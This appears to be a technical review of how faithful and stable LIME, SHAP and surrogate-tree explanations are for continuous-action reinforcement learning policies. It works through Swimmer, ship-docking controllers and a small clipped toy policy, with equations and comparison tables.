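# Faithfulness and stability of LIME and SHAP explanations for continuous-action reinforcement learning policies

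## Continuous-action policies and what it means to explain them

LIME and SHAP explain a single output of a trained machine-learning model by giving each input a number for its part in that output. LIME gets these numbers by fitting a simple model around one decision. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from a game-theory rule for dividing a joint payoff. Saulières (2026) notes in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that researchers originally used both methods to explain classifiers. Researchers later applied them to reinforcement learning, including programs that steer robots or run air compressors. Before relying on these numbers, an engineer needs to know whether they match what the program computes and whether a second run would produce the same ones.

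### States, actions and returns

A reinforcement learning agent learns by acting. At each time step it receives a list of numbers that describe its situation (the state), picks an action, and gets back a new state and a numerical reward. The policy is the function from state to action. An episode is one run from a starting state to a stopping point, and the return is the sum of the rewards along the way. Many authors discount that sum. For example, *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) multiplies a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return.

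*Swimmer*, a standard test task, simulates a robot in a two-dimensional pool, according to the Farama Foundation's documentation. The robot is a chain of three rigid links with a motorised hinge, or rotor, at each of the two joints. The state's 8 readings are the angle of the front tip, the angles of the two rotors, the tip's velocity along each axis of the pool, and the angular velocities of the tip and both rotors. They do not include the robot's position. The action is a pair of torques, each between −1 and 1 newton metre. The reward at each step is the tip's forward speed minus 0.0001 times the squared size of the action. This penalty never exceeds 0.0002, so the return in effect measures distance travelled forward. Episodes cannot end early, and each lasts 1,000 steps of 0.04 seconds. In *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues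 trained an agent on this task that had an average return of 353.5 over 100 episodes, or about 14 metres of forward travel per episode.

A continuous action, such as a torque, is a real number, whereas a game-playing agent might choose from a short list of buttons. Dividing torques into discrete levels scales badly with the number of joints. Lillicrap and colleagues count 2,187 combinations for a seven-joint arm with only three levels per joint.

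### From network output to torque

Studies in this area often use four training algorithms: deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), its extension TD3, soft actor-critic (SAC) and proximal policy optimization (PPO). All four train an actor, a neural network that maps the state to numbers for each action dimension. The differences among the algorithms mostly don't matter for explaining the trained policy.

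In DDPG, the network outputs the action directly. Lillicrap and colleagues add random noise during training so that the agent explores, and switch it off for testing. TD3 keeps that design. PPO and SAC instead train a probability distribution over actions. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), a small network outputs the mean of a Gaussian, and the agent samples its action from that Gaussian. SAC samples too, but *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) uses the mean action for evaluation and reports that this generally gives a higher return. Without the noise or sampling, each policy is a deterministic function from a state to a vector of real numbers, and LIME or SHAP can treat it like any other model.

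There is also a mathematical reason to explain the mean. With discrete actions, an explanation can show how a reading changes the probability of choosing "left". Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) point out in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* that any particular torque has probability zero under a continuous distribution, so they explain the expected action. Their definition assumes a Gaussian of fixed spread. In the policies that *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes, the spread also depends on the state, and an explanation of the mean omits a reading's effect on the spread. This omission doesn't matter if the agent runs with sampling off, but it leaves part of the agent's behaviour unexplained if sampling is on.

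Motors have limits, so something must keep the action inside them. *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) calls a Gaussian with tanh squashing the most common action distribution in continuous control. The network produces a raw number $u$, and $\tanh(u)$ always lies between −1 and 1. *Wasserstein Proximal Policy Gradient* (2026) then stretches the result to the range of the actuator:

$$a = \frac{a_{\max} - a_{\min}}{2}\,\tanh(u) + \frac{a_{\max} + a_{\min}}{2}$$

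The blunter alternative is clipping, which replaces anything beyond a limit with the limit itself.

Both tanh and clipping produce saturation, a region where the action sits at or near its limit and small changes in the state have little or no effect on it. The slope of tanh is $1 - \tanh^2(u)$, which is 1 at $u = 0$, about 0.07 at $u = 2$ and 0.01 at $u = 3$. Past a clipping limit the slope is exactly zero. Saturation is a known problem in training. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), which trains controllers for an underwater vehicle, prefers tanh because hard clipping removes the training signal for any sample beyond the bound. Saturation has a similar effect on explanations after training because, by the chain rule, the torque's sensitivity to a sensor reading is multiplied by the same slope. An analyst can avoid this by explaining $u$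 instead of $a$. The attributions then stay informative at the limits, but they describe the value before it is limited, not the command sent to the motor.

### Attributions and gradients

A post-hoc explanation is computed for a finished policy without changing it. Saulières contrasts these explanations with policies that people can read directly, such as short sets of rules. The post-hoc explanations discussed here consist of attributions, each a number for how much one input feature contributed to one output. For Swimmer, a full set covers 8 readings and 2 torques, which makes 16 numbers per time step and 16,000 per episode. With SHAP, the average action plus the values for all the readings must equal the action. If a rotor's torque is 0.7 and its average is 0.1, its eight values sum to 0.6.

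The simplest attribution is the gradient, $\partial a / \partial s_j$, which is the rate at which the action changes with reading $j$. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (Bezold, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) ranks the inputs of an air-compressor controller by the absolute value of the gradient, averaged over 800 randomly generated states. System pressure ranked first in every configuration. Such rankings depend on the units of the readings. In Swimmer, one gradient is in newton metres per radian and another in newton metres per metre-per-second, so comparing them means little unless the readings are scaled first, as Bezold and colleagues scaled theirs.

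Integrated gradients, which Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list among the options for reinforcement learning, use a reference state $s'$ as well as the state $s$ under explanation. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from $s'$ to $s$ and multiplies by the distance that each reading travels:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (s_j - s'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial a}{\partial s_j}\big(s' + t(s - s')\big)\,dt$$

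These values sum to $a(s) - a(s')$. They can be large at a saturated state where the plain gradient is zero, because the path may cross an unsaturated stretch. The drawback is that they depend on the choice of $s'$. All zeros is reasonable for Swimmer, where it means a straight body at rest, but an empty tank is probably not a reasonable choice for a compressor.

### What changes when the output is a motor command

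An explanation of a classifier usually concerns the score of one label, but a torque has a size and a sign that gives its direction. If the torque is −0.8, a hard push one way, and a sensor reading has an attribution of +0.5, that reading weakened the push. Anyone who takes "positive" to mean "made the agent act" will get the effect backwards. Testing an explanation is also harder. With a classifier, one can check whether removing an important feature changes the decision. Removing a feature from the policy's input only makes the torque larger or smaller, so someone has to decide how big a change counts as large.

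Most robots have several outputs, and a reading can matter for one and hardly at all for another. In the Swimmer agent of Engelhardt and colleagues, the tip's sideways velocity contributes heavily to the first rotor's torque and little to the second's. Because action dimensions can also have very different ranges, Engelhardt and colleagues divide by each dimension's standard deviation before averaging across dimensions. Bezold and colleagues explain the sum of all the compressors' setpoints, which makes sense because the machines feed the same air system. A sum would work poorly for Swimmer, because a reading that adds 0.5 to one torque and subtracts 0.5 from the other would score zero.

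States along a trajectory are not independent samples, because each follows from the one before. A trained Swimmer repeats much the same stroke, so its angles and angular velocities rise and fall in a fixed relation, and many physically possible combinations of readings never occur. An explanation method that changes one reading and holds the others fixed can easily produce one of these unvisited states. The network still outputs a torque there, but nothing in training made that output sensible. Ordinary supervised models also have correlated inputs, but in reinforcement learning the policy itself helps determine which states occur.

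A policy's actions also affect its later inputs. A wrong torque at step 200 changes the state at step 201 and everything after it, whereas a classifier that mislabels one photograph still sees the same next photograph. How much this matters depends on the task. Engelhardt and colleagues describe environments in which a small change in action can lead to catastrophic failure, and contrast Hopper, a robot that can fall irreversibly, with Swimmer, which cannot fall. In a task like Hopper, an input reading with a small attribution at every step could still determine the return. Bezold and colleagues recognise that behaviour emerges from repeated interaction with the system, and compute SHAP values at each step of a designed sweep of pressure and demand. However, each value still concerns one action, with the state taken as given.

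### Faithfulness, stability and agreement

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the policy computes, and whether an explanation counts as faithful depends on the test. Cheng and colleagues describe the usual test, which removes the features that the explanation marks as critical and measures how far the agent's performance drops. Performance here means return, but LIME and SHAP, as people normally apply them to policies, explain the action, and a feature can change the action without changing the return. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that turns right at a junction because a road sign points right, when the left-hand route is exactly as long. An attribution that gives the sign full credit passes a test based on actions but fails one based on return, so a claim of faithfulness should name the test used.

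Faithfulness is also different from plausibility. Bezold and colleagues computed SHAP values for a controller after only five training iterations and found that the level of one compressor ranked as the most important input, above pressure and forecast demand. Their conclusion that explanations are informative only once the policy performs reasonably well seems too strong, because a barely trained network may really respond to the wrong input, and an explanation that shows this is faithful. The odd ranking alone is not enough to tell whether the network or the attribution is at fault.

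Stability is how little an explanation changes in response to things that should not matter, such as a new random seed in the sampling or a tiny shift in the state. Agreement is how similar two methods' attributions are for the same decision. People also compare methods by their average rankings, which is a looser standard. Bezold and colleagues do this for SHAP and gradients and find largely the same order. The one exception is a three-compressor setup with three forecast values, where SHAP ranks a compressor's level above the first forecast value and gradients rank it below. They treat the overall match as robust evidence about what drives the policy, but it is weaker evidence than that because two methods can agree and both be wrong.

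None of the three properties guarantees another. An explanation that always gives each of Swimmer's eight readings one eighth of the credit is perfectly stable, and two analysts who both use it will agree completely, but it is useless. An explanation can also be accurate but change abruptly. The one-input policy $a = \mathrm{clip}(2x, -1, 1)$ has a gradient of 2 at $x = 0.49$ and 0 at $x = 0.51$. Both values are exactly right as local slopes, but the attribution drops to zero over a shift that moves the action only from 0.98 to 1. Whether this counts against the gradient depends on whether a shift of 0.02 should matter, and for a policy with hard limits there may be no neutral answer. Correct attributions can also disagree at a single point. At $x = 0.51$, integrated gradients from a reference of 0 give an attribution of 1, while the plain gradient gives 0, because the gradient measures the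 effect of a further small change in $x$ and integrated gradients measure the whole change in the action since $x = 0$.

### A policy small enough to check by hand

Real policies are too large for anyone to know the right attribution in advance, so a toy is useful. It has one motor and two readings, an angle $\theta$ and an angular velocity $\omega$:

$$a(\theta, \omega) = \mathrm{clip}(2\theta + \omega,\, -1,\, 1)$$

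The agent visits only two states, equally often: $(0.4, 0.4)$, where the action is 1, and $(-0.4, -0.4)$, where it is −1. The mean action is therefore 0. The decision to explain is at $\theta = 0.4$, $\omega = 0.4$, where the sum inside the brackets is 1.2, so the action is saturated. The formula gives $\theta$ twice the weight of $\omega$, but the two readings are equal in both visited states, so either one alone is enough to predict the action. For an unvisited state such as $(0.4, -0.4)$, the formula returns 0.4, an action the agent never takes.

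## Fitting a simple model around one decision: LIME and linear model trees

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates the policy near one state with a linear formula, whose coefficients are the attributions. Because LIME uses only the policy's inputs and outputs, it works the same way on a neural network as on a controller whose code the analyst can't see.

For discrete actions, *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) treats action selection as a classification task, and LIME returns one explanation for each available action. A continuous action such as a torque is a real number, so explaining it requires what *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) calls regression mode.

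### One torque, step by step

To explain a Swimmer torque, LIME creates a few thousand artificial states by adding random noise to the readings, and queries the policy at each one. It gives more weight to artificial states closer to the real state, then fits a separate linear model for each action dimension. Swimmer therefore needs two fits with eight coefficients each, and both can use the same queries.

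*Coherent Local Explanations for Mathematical Optimization* (2025) gives the general objective for a real-valued output. With squared error and a ridge penalty, which Garreau and von Luxburg describe as the default, the problem for action dimension $k$ at state $s$ is

$$\min_{b,\,\beta}\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\Big(a_k(s^{(i)}) - b - \sum_j \beta_j s^{(i)}_j\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j \beta_j^2, \qquad w_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d(s^{(i)}, s)^2}{\nu^2}\right)$$

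Here $s^{(i)}$ is an artificial state, $d$ is a distance, and $\beta_j$ is the attribution of reading $j$. The penalty $\lambda$ pulls the coefficients towards zero. A sparse version instead caps the number of non-zero coefficients. *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) gives the default cap as six. For Swimmer, which has eight readings, that would force at least two coefficients to zero, however much those readings matter.

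The kernel width $\nu$ sets how far from $s$ a sample can lie and still influence the fit. Gaudel and colleagues give its default as 0.75, while Garreau and von Luxburg give 0.75 times the number of features, which makes it 6 for Swimmer. If the readings have unit variance and LIME draws 5,000 samples around the state with the same variance, the weighted samples carry about as much information as 4,940 equally weighted ones at a width of 6, but only about 117 at a width of 0.75. Anyone who publishes a LIME explanation of a policy should therefore state the width.

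The usual measure of fit is the local $R^2$, which compares the surrogate $g$ with the policy on the artificial states:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \big(a_k(s^{(i)}) - g(s^{(i)})\big)^2}{\sum_i \big(a_k(s^{(i)}) - \bar a_k\big)^2}$$

A value of 1 means a perfect match. A value of 0 means the surrogate does no better than always predicting the mean action $\bar a_k$, and a negative value means it does worse.

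### Kernel width near a saturated action

With a narrow kernel, LIME recovers the local slopes of the toy policy $a = \mathrm{clip}(2\theta + \omega, -1, 1)$. At $(\theta, \omega) = (0.25, 0.25)$, the action is 0.75, which is unsaturated, so the fitted slopes are 2 and 1 with an $R^2$ of 1. At $(0.4, 0.4)$, the action is saturated and every nearby state also produces an action of 1, so both slopes are 0.

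A wider kernel at $(0.4, 0.4)$ mixes the saturated and unsaturated regions. If the samples are Gaussian and centred on the state, each fitted slope equals the policy's average slope over the weighted samples (ignoring the ridge penalty). For the toy policy, the fitted slopes are 2 and 1 multiplied by the share of the weight in the unsaturated region. The table gives these slopes for several values of $\rho$, the standard deviation of the samples after weighting. If LIME draws samples with standard deviation $\tau$, then $1/\rho^2 = 1/\tau^2 + 2/\nu^2$.

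| Spread $\rho$ | Slope for $\theta$ | Slope for $\omega$ | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | near 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.71 |

The ratio of the two slopes is right in every row where they aren't zero, but their size depends almost entirely on the width. $R^2$ is a poor guide for choosing the width because it keeps rising as the samples spread out, so choosing the best fit would select the row that least reflects the decision at $(0.4, 0.4)$. When the width is narrow and every sampled action is 1, $R^2$ is undefined because its denominator is zero, even though the surrogate reproduces the policy exactly. A low $R^2$ at a motor's limit therefore doesn't show that the explanation is bad.

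### Bins instead of slopes

The standard software for tabular data computes these slopes only if the user changes a setting. By default, LIME first sorts each continuous reading into one of four bins, with boundaries at the quartiles of a dataset (*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, 2020). The linear model then gets a 1 for each reading that falls in the same bin as in the explained state and a 0 otherwise. A coefficient therefore measures how much the torque changes when a reading moves out of its current bin. It is in newton metres, whereas a slope for an angle is in newton metres per radian.

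In the toy, each reading takes only the values 0.4 and −0.4, so two bins are enough. The four possible combinations give these actions:

| $\theta$ | $\omega$ | Action | Visited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | yes |
| 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 | no |
| −0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 | no |
| −0.4 | −0.4 | −1 | yes |

Let $z_\theta$ and $z_\omega$ be 1 when the reading is in the upper bin. Without the ridge penalty, the fit is $-1 + 1.4 z_\theta + 0.6 z_\omega$, which matches all four rows exactly. The kernel width doesn't change this fit, because its error is zero under any weighting. So for the same decision, LIME returns attributions of 0 and 0 with a narrow kernel on raw readings, and 1.4 and 0.6 with bins. Both are correct, because the slopes measure the effect of a slight further change in a reading, while the bin coefficients measure the effect of moving a reading to the other side of zero.

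### A good fit on states the agent never visits

The binned fit has an $R^2$ of 1, but the division into 1.4 and 0.6 comes entirely from the two unvisited states. In the visited states, the readings always change together, so any two coefficients that add up to 2 fit equally well. A second policy, $\mathrm{clip}(\theta + 2\omega, -1, 1)$, takes the same actions as the first in both visited states, but LIME gives it attributions of 0.6 and 1.4, again with an $R^2$ of 1.

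Whether this is a fault depends on what the explanation is for. The two policies are different functions, and LIME describes each accurately. But someone who wants to know what drives the agent's behaviour in operation gets an answer that depends on outputs the agent never uses. Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022) raise this objection to LIME and SHAP for robots in *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*. They argue that explanations built on unrealistic samples use predictions that don't fairly represent the model, though they don't measure how much this matters for their own agent.

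$R^2$ can also understate how well the formula works in practice. A Swimmer policy could be nearly linear along its usual stroke and bend sharply elsewhere. Adding independent noise to the eight readings would then give a low $R^2$. A quick check is to compute $R^2$ again on stored states from real episodes that lie near the explained state. This tests whether the formula predicts the agent's actions in states the agent visits. It can't confirm the individual coefficients if the readings move together in those states.

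### Narrower samples and more flexible surrogates

The most detailed measurements of the trade-off between locality and fit come from classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about policies that output torques. Gaudel and colleagues used LIME, with binning switched off, to explain a random forest trained on wine data. For one wine, a kernel width of 0.1 gave every feature a coefficient of zero, and increasing the width from 0.75 to 100 changed how the features ranked. For the two wines they plot, the surrogate accounted for at most 60% of the variation in the forest's output.

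They attribute the empty explanations to LIME choosing its samples without regard to the kernel width and weighting them afterwards. With a narrow kernel, nearly all the weight falls on the explained point itself, and one point can't determine a slope. Their alternative, S-LIME, draws the samples at the scale of the kernel width and weights them equally. As the width shrinks, its coefficients approach the gradient of any differentiable model.

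With the best width for each method, S-LIME raised the average $R^2$ for a small neural network from 0.72 to 0.97 on diabetes data, and from 0.31 to 0.79 on Compas, a dataset about criminal defendants. For a logistic regression on Compas, where the features the model uses are known, LIME's explanations recovered 52% of them and S-LIME's recovered 100%. Gaudel and colleagues conclude that S-LIME is strictly more faithful except on piecewise-constant models such as decision trees, where the gradient is zero almost everywhere. That is slightly too strong, since the image network VGG16 scored 0.56 with S-LIME and 0.57 with LIME on handwritten digits. The best width also varied a lot from case to case. For three time series given to the same deep network, it was 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02.

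For a policy network, S-LIME fixes the sampling problem but not saturation. At a motor's limit, a very narrow S-LIME explanation converges to zero, as the gradient does. If the analyst has the network's weights, software can compute the gradient exactly without sampling. S-LIME seems most useful when the policy is a black box, or when the analyst wants the average effect over a region of a chosen size.

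Other variants replace the linear formula. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey, describes one that fits curves and averages over resampled data, and another that adapts the kernel while it fits the surrogate. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) fit an ordinary decision tree to the perturbed samples and rewrite it as a small neural network. They then soften its yes-or-no splits into gradual ones and adjust all the splits together to reduce the weighted error. For regression, each leaf starts with the average output of its samples. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos report consistently better fidelity than the usual LIME surrogates on benchmark tabular datasets.

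They measure fidelity by $R^2$ on perturbed samples, so the gain doesn't show that the surrogate fits better in the states the policy visits. A more flexible surrogate is also harder to read than LIME's linear model. A linear coefficient has a sign and a unit, which matter for a torque, but a tree's importance scores need not have either.

### Linear pieces over the whole state space

LIME fits a new surrogate for every decision, whereas a linear model tree divides the state space into regions once. A chain of yes-or-no tests on the readings leads to one of these regions, called a leaf, which holds one linear formula per action. Looking up an explanation then takes almost no time, which matters on a moving ship.

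Gjærum and colleagues built a linear model tree for a simulated vessel that docks in Trondheim harbour. The vessel's PPO policy takes nine inputs, including the distance to the berth, the heading error, the velocities, and the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle. Its five actions are the force and angle of each of two rotating stern thrusters and the sideways force of a bow thruster. To grow the tree, the program tries a grid of thresholds on each input, fits a linear regression on either side, and keeps the split that most reduces the error. This greedy method may miss a good split that only becomes available after a poor one, so the researchers add a little randomness to explore more trees. They limit the number of leaves rather than the depth, so the tree can grow deepest where the policy is most complicated.

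Their first tree had 681 leaves. Its average error was between 7.6% and 9.3% of each action's range, and it failed about 3% more often than the policy when it steered the vessel. To get these results, they needed repeated rounds of sampling, in which they ran the tree in the simulator and added data from the episodes it failed.

*Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2021) improved on this fit by using simple domain knowledge to set the order in which the program looked for splits: position and heading first, then the obstacle readings, then velocity. A tree built this way with 312 leaves had average errors of about 1.3% to 2.2%, compared with 3.8% to 7.8% for a tree with 467 leaves and no prescribed order. Even a tree with 100 leaves did better than the 467-leaf tree when it followed the order, and the extra rounds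 of sampling became unnecessary.

Some errors were much larger than these averages. For the force of the first stern thruster, the 312-leaf tree had a mean absolute error of 3.6 kilonewtons, with a standard deviation of 7.8. An error in one action can also matter more or less than its size suggests. If a thruster exerts no force, its angle is irrelevant, and many combinations of force and angle push the ship in the same way. Gjærum and colleagues therefore also compared the total force and turning moment on the vessel, and found that the tree's values were very similar to the policy's but not identical.

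By contrast, Camilleri's (2025) bachelor's thesis, *Explainability of reinforcement learning agents within simulated environments*, found that surrogates copied discrete policies reliably but struggled with continuous control. The docking trees suggest that much of this difficulty comes from how the surrogate divides the state space.

Linear model U-trees, a related family, usually copy an agent's Q-values, its estimates of the return that follows each action, rather than its actions. Green and Sheppard (2024) fit Q-values this way in *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning* and found that pruning a finished tree brought its Q-values closer to the agent's. An attribution from such a tree concerns predicted return, so it isn't comparable with a LIME coefficient for a torque.

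### Slanted boundaries: ORCAID

The toy policy saturates along the slanted lines $2\theta + \omega = 1$ and $2\theta + \omega = -1$. A tree that tests one reading at a time can only approximate a slanted line with a staircase of small regions. An oblique tree, which tests weighted sums of readings, needs two splits and three leaves to reproduce the toy policy exactly.

*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to policies trained with DDPG. The program runs the policy, groups the visited states into clusters, and samples new states by adding noise to the cluster centres. This keeps the data closer to real operation than uniform sampling would. The program then tries random splitting planes through the data and refines the best. It fits a linear regression for each action dimension in each leaf, drops readings that barely reduce the error, and merges neighbouring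 leaves that one formula can fit. Finally, it lets the surrogate control the agent, collects states where the surrogate's action is far from the policy's, and refits.

For Swimmer, one ORCAID surrogate divides all states into two regions. In one, the first torque rises with the first rotor's angle (coefficient 0.4) and falls with the second's (−0.8). In the other, the signs reverse (−0.8 and 1.0). A single global importance score for each angle would not show this reversal.

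The test covered nine control tasks, with three policies per task and three surrogates per policy. The closest competitor was Cubist, an older program that learns rules with linear formulas but tests one reading at a time. In the table, return is a percentage of the original policy's return, error is the mean squared action error on test data, in thousandths, and size is the number of coefficients and conditions in the surrogate.

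| Task | Return: ORCAID / Cubist | Error: ORCAID / Cubist | Size: ORCAID / Cubist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 98 / 97 | 17 / 22 | 24 / 49 |
| Pendulum | 92 / 95 | 24 / 21 | 59 / 250 |
| Lunar Lander | 90 / 88 | 71 / 64 | 316 / 1,161 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 84 / 82 | 15 / 8 | 19 / 27 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 103 / 69 | 12 / 12 | 146 / 1,595 |
| Reacher | 80 / 81 | 3 / 2 | 457 / 4,820 |
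| Swimmer | 90 / 101 | 59 / 36 | 62 / 2,761 |
| Hopper | 89 / 86 | 51 / 46 | 720 / 850 |
| Half Cheetah | 78 / 85 | 51 / 42 | 3,215 / 7,500 |

Cubist has a lower average error than ORCAID on seven of the nine tasks, so Lopez-Miguel and colleagues' own results don't support their claim that ORCAID represents the policies more accurately than its competitors. ORCAID does get fairly close to Cubist with a much smaller model, which matters if a person is going to read it. But its model for Half Cheetah still has 3,215 parameters, far more than anyone could take in. The evidence on readability comes from parameter counts and ratings by six language models, with a study on people left for later.

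Action error is a weak predictor of return. On Hopper, an ordinary decision tree had an error of 56, close to ORCAID's 51, but earned only 17% of the policy's return, while ORCAID earned 89%. RuleFit, another rule learner, had a larger error of 77 and still earned 85%. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues note that small deviations compound over an episode. When the deviations occur probably matters too, since an error when the robot is about to fall reduces return more than the same error in mid-stride.

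### Counting identical actions

For discrete actions, a simpler fidelity score is the percentage of states in which the surrogate and the policy choose the same action. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) use this score in *ReShap*. They run a trained policy for 1,000 episodes, record every visited state and action, and fit three surrogates to the records: a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression. They compute SHAP values for the same states only to describe the policy, not to fit the surrogates. They test the method on two Atari games and a version of Lunar Lander with four engine commands.

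The score has weaknesses even there. In both Atari games, one of the three training algorithms produced a policy that always chose the same action, which any surrogate matches perfectly. In Lunar Lander, with a policy trained by DQN, a discrete-action algorithm, the decision tree agreed with the policy in 78% of states but achieved 45.6% of its return, while logistic regression agreed in only 73% and achieved 198.4%. Qian and colleagues therefore treat return as the main measure and fidelity as secondary.

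The score doesn't work for real-valued actions. A surrogate whose torque is off by 0.001 newton metres everywhere never produces an identical action, so it scores 0%, the same as one that always applies torque in the wrong direction. Counting actions as identical within some tolerance doesn't fully solve this, because the right tolerance depends on the task. Mean squared error needs no tolerance, but the action dimensions must be on a common scale.

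Saturation causes the opposite problem. The toy agent's action is always 1 or −1 in the states it visits. A surrogate that outputs the sign of $\theta$ matches the action every time, and so does one that outputs the sign of $\omega$. Both score 100%, but the first attributes the action entirely to $\theta$ and the second entirely to $\omega$.

### Explaining the surrogate instead of the policy

The coefficients in a leaf describe the surrogate tree exactly, but how well they describe the policy depends on how closely the tree matches it. Gjærum and colleagues note that if a tree were accurate enough to replace the policy, its attributions would be correct by construction. Their trees aren't that accurate. On one difficult approach, the policy docks successfully but the 467-leaf tree hits the harbour.

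A surrogate can match the policy's actions closely and still get the slopes wrong, and attributions depend on the slopes. Suppose a leaf covers 5% of a reading's range, with the reading and the action both scaled from 0 to 1. If the surrogate is 0.02 too high at one end and 0.02 too low at the other, its slope is off by 0.8. A surrogate with an average error of 2% can therefore give badly wrong attributions, especially if it is a tree with hundreds of narrow leaves.

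The way the docking papers turn a leaf into attributions loses more information. The share of reading $j$ is its coefficient times its value, divided by the sum of the absolute values of all such products:

$$I_j = \frac{\beta_j s_j}{\sum_m |\beta_m s_m|}$$

This ignores the tests that led to the leaf, and it is undefined when the leaf's formula is a constant. The three-leaf oblique tree for the toy policy shows both problems. It copies the policy perfectly, but both visited states fall in leaves with a constant output of 1 or −1, so all the useful information is in the splits and the formula yields no attributions.

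The formula also depends on where each reading's zero is set. When the ship is at the berth, its distance to the berth is about zero, so that reading gets almost no credit, whatever its coefficient. Gjærum and colleagues found that obstacle distance and direction dominated the explanations there, and considered this correct because those readings were changing while the distance to the berth was nearly constant. But the formula could have produced the same ranking even if the policy were very sensitive to small drifts from the berth.

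The tree and the policy differed most in episodes where the policy failed, which are the ones an engineer would most want explained. Gjærum and colleagues suggest running the tree alongside the policy and alerting an operator when their actions differ widely. A large difference would also be a reason to distrust the attributions, though a small one wouldn't prove that the slopes are right.

A surrogate can help find weaknesses in a policy without fitting it closely, because it is used only to form a hypothesis that is then tested on the policy itself. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues take a rule from the surrogate, mirror the region where it applies, and impose the mirrored rule on the original policy to see whether the return improves. If it does, the policy has probably failed to learn a symmetry of the task. In Swimmer, Hopper and the inverted pendulum, surrogates with only two regions were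 often enough to find such a weakness.

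## Computing Shapley values for a vector of actions

SHAP compares the explained state with a stored set of other states, the background data, and divides the difference in action among the readings. It has no kernel width or bins to choose, but the choice of background data matters about as much for SHAP as the kernel width does for LIME.

In game-theory terms, the readings are the players and the action is the payoff. Suppose all eight Swimmer readings start unknown and become known one at a time. Each new reading moves the expected torque up or down by an amount that depends on which readings came before it. A reading's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all 40,320 possible orders.

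### The formula and its axioms

Let $v_k(S)$ be the expected value of action dimension $k$ when only the readings in the set $S$ are known. Game theorists call $v_k$ the value function of a coalition. It has nothing to do with the value functions of reinforcement learning, which predict return. With $n$ readings, the Shapley value of reading $j$ for action dimension $k$ is

$$\phi_{j,k} = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v_k(S \cup \{j\}) - v_k(S)\big]$$

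The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the readings in $S$ come before $j$.

A policy network needs all its inputs, so $v_k(S)$ needs a rule for the missing ones. The usual rule keeps the known readings at their actual values, takes the others from a background state $b^{(i)}$, queries the policy, and averages over all $N$ background states:

$$v_k(S) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_k\big(s_S,\, b^{(i)}_{\bar S}\big)$$

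This gives marginal Shapley values, which fill in the missing readings without regard to the known ones. Conditional and causal versions take the known readings into account and can give different attributions.

The appeal of the formula is that no other satisfies four axioms, which Beechey and colleagues restate for the mean of a continuous action:

- **Efficiency:** the attributions add up to the action with all readings known minus the action with none known.
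- **Linearity:** if one policy's action is a weighted average of two other policies' actions, its attributions are the same weighted average of theirs.
- **Symmetry:** two readings that make the same difference to every set of other readings get the same attribution.
- **Nullity:** a reading that never makes a difference gets zero.

Nullity doesn't follow from the other three properties, although Beechey and colleagues state that it does. Splitting the credit equally among all the readings satisfies efficiency, linearity and symmetry, but still gives credit to a reading that has no effect on the policy's output.

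With all readings known, $v_k$ is the action itself. With none known, it is the mean action over the background data, $\bar a_k$. Efficiency therefore gives, for each action dimension,

$$a_k(s) - \bar a_k = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \phi_{j,k}$$

Each torque has its own mean and its own set of attributions. The extra torques add little computation, because a single query to the policy returns all of them. Shapley values are linear in the function being explained, so an analyst can combine the attributions for separate action dimensions after computing them. For example, the attributions for the sum of a compressor station's setpoints are the sums of the attributions for each setpoint. Tanh isn't linear, so an analyst can't convert attributions for the network's raw output $u$ into attributions for the torque.

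### The toy policy in full

For the toy policy $a = \mathrm{clip}(2\theta + \omega, -1, 1)$, the background data are the two visited states, $(0.4, 0.4)$ and $(-0.4, -0.4)$. The explained decision is the policy's action at $(0.4, 0.4)$.

| Known readings | States queried | Actions | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0.4, 0.4), (−0.4, −0.4) | 1, −1 | 0 |
| $\theta$ | (0.4, 0.4), (0.4, −0.4) | 1, 0.4 | 0.7 |
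| $\omega$ | (0.4, 0.4), (−0.4, 0.4) | 1, −0.4 | 0.3 |
| both | (0.4, 0.4) | 1 | 1 |

The two readings can be added in two orders. If $\theta$ comes first, it raises the expected action from 0 to 0.7, and $\omega$ adds 0.3. If $\omega$ comes first, it adds 0.3 and $\theta$ adds 0.7. Averaging over the two orders gives attributions of 0.7 for $\theta$ and 0.3 for $\omega$, which sum to the action minus the mean action, $1 - 0$.

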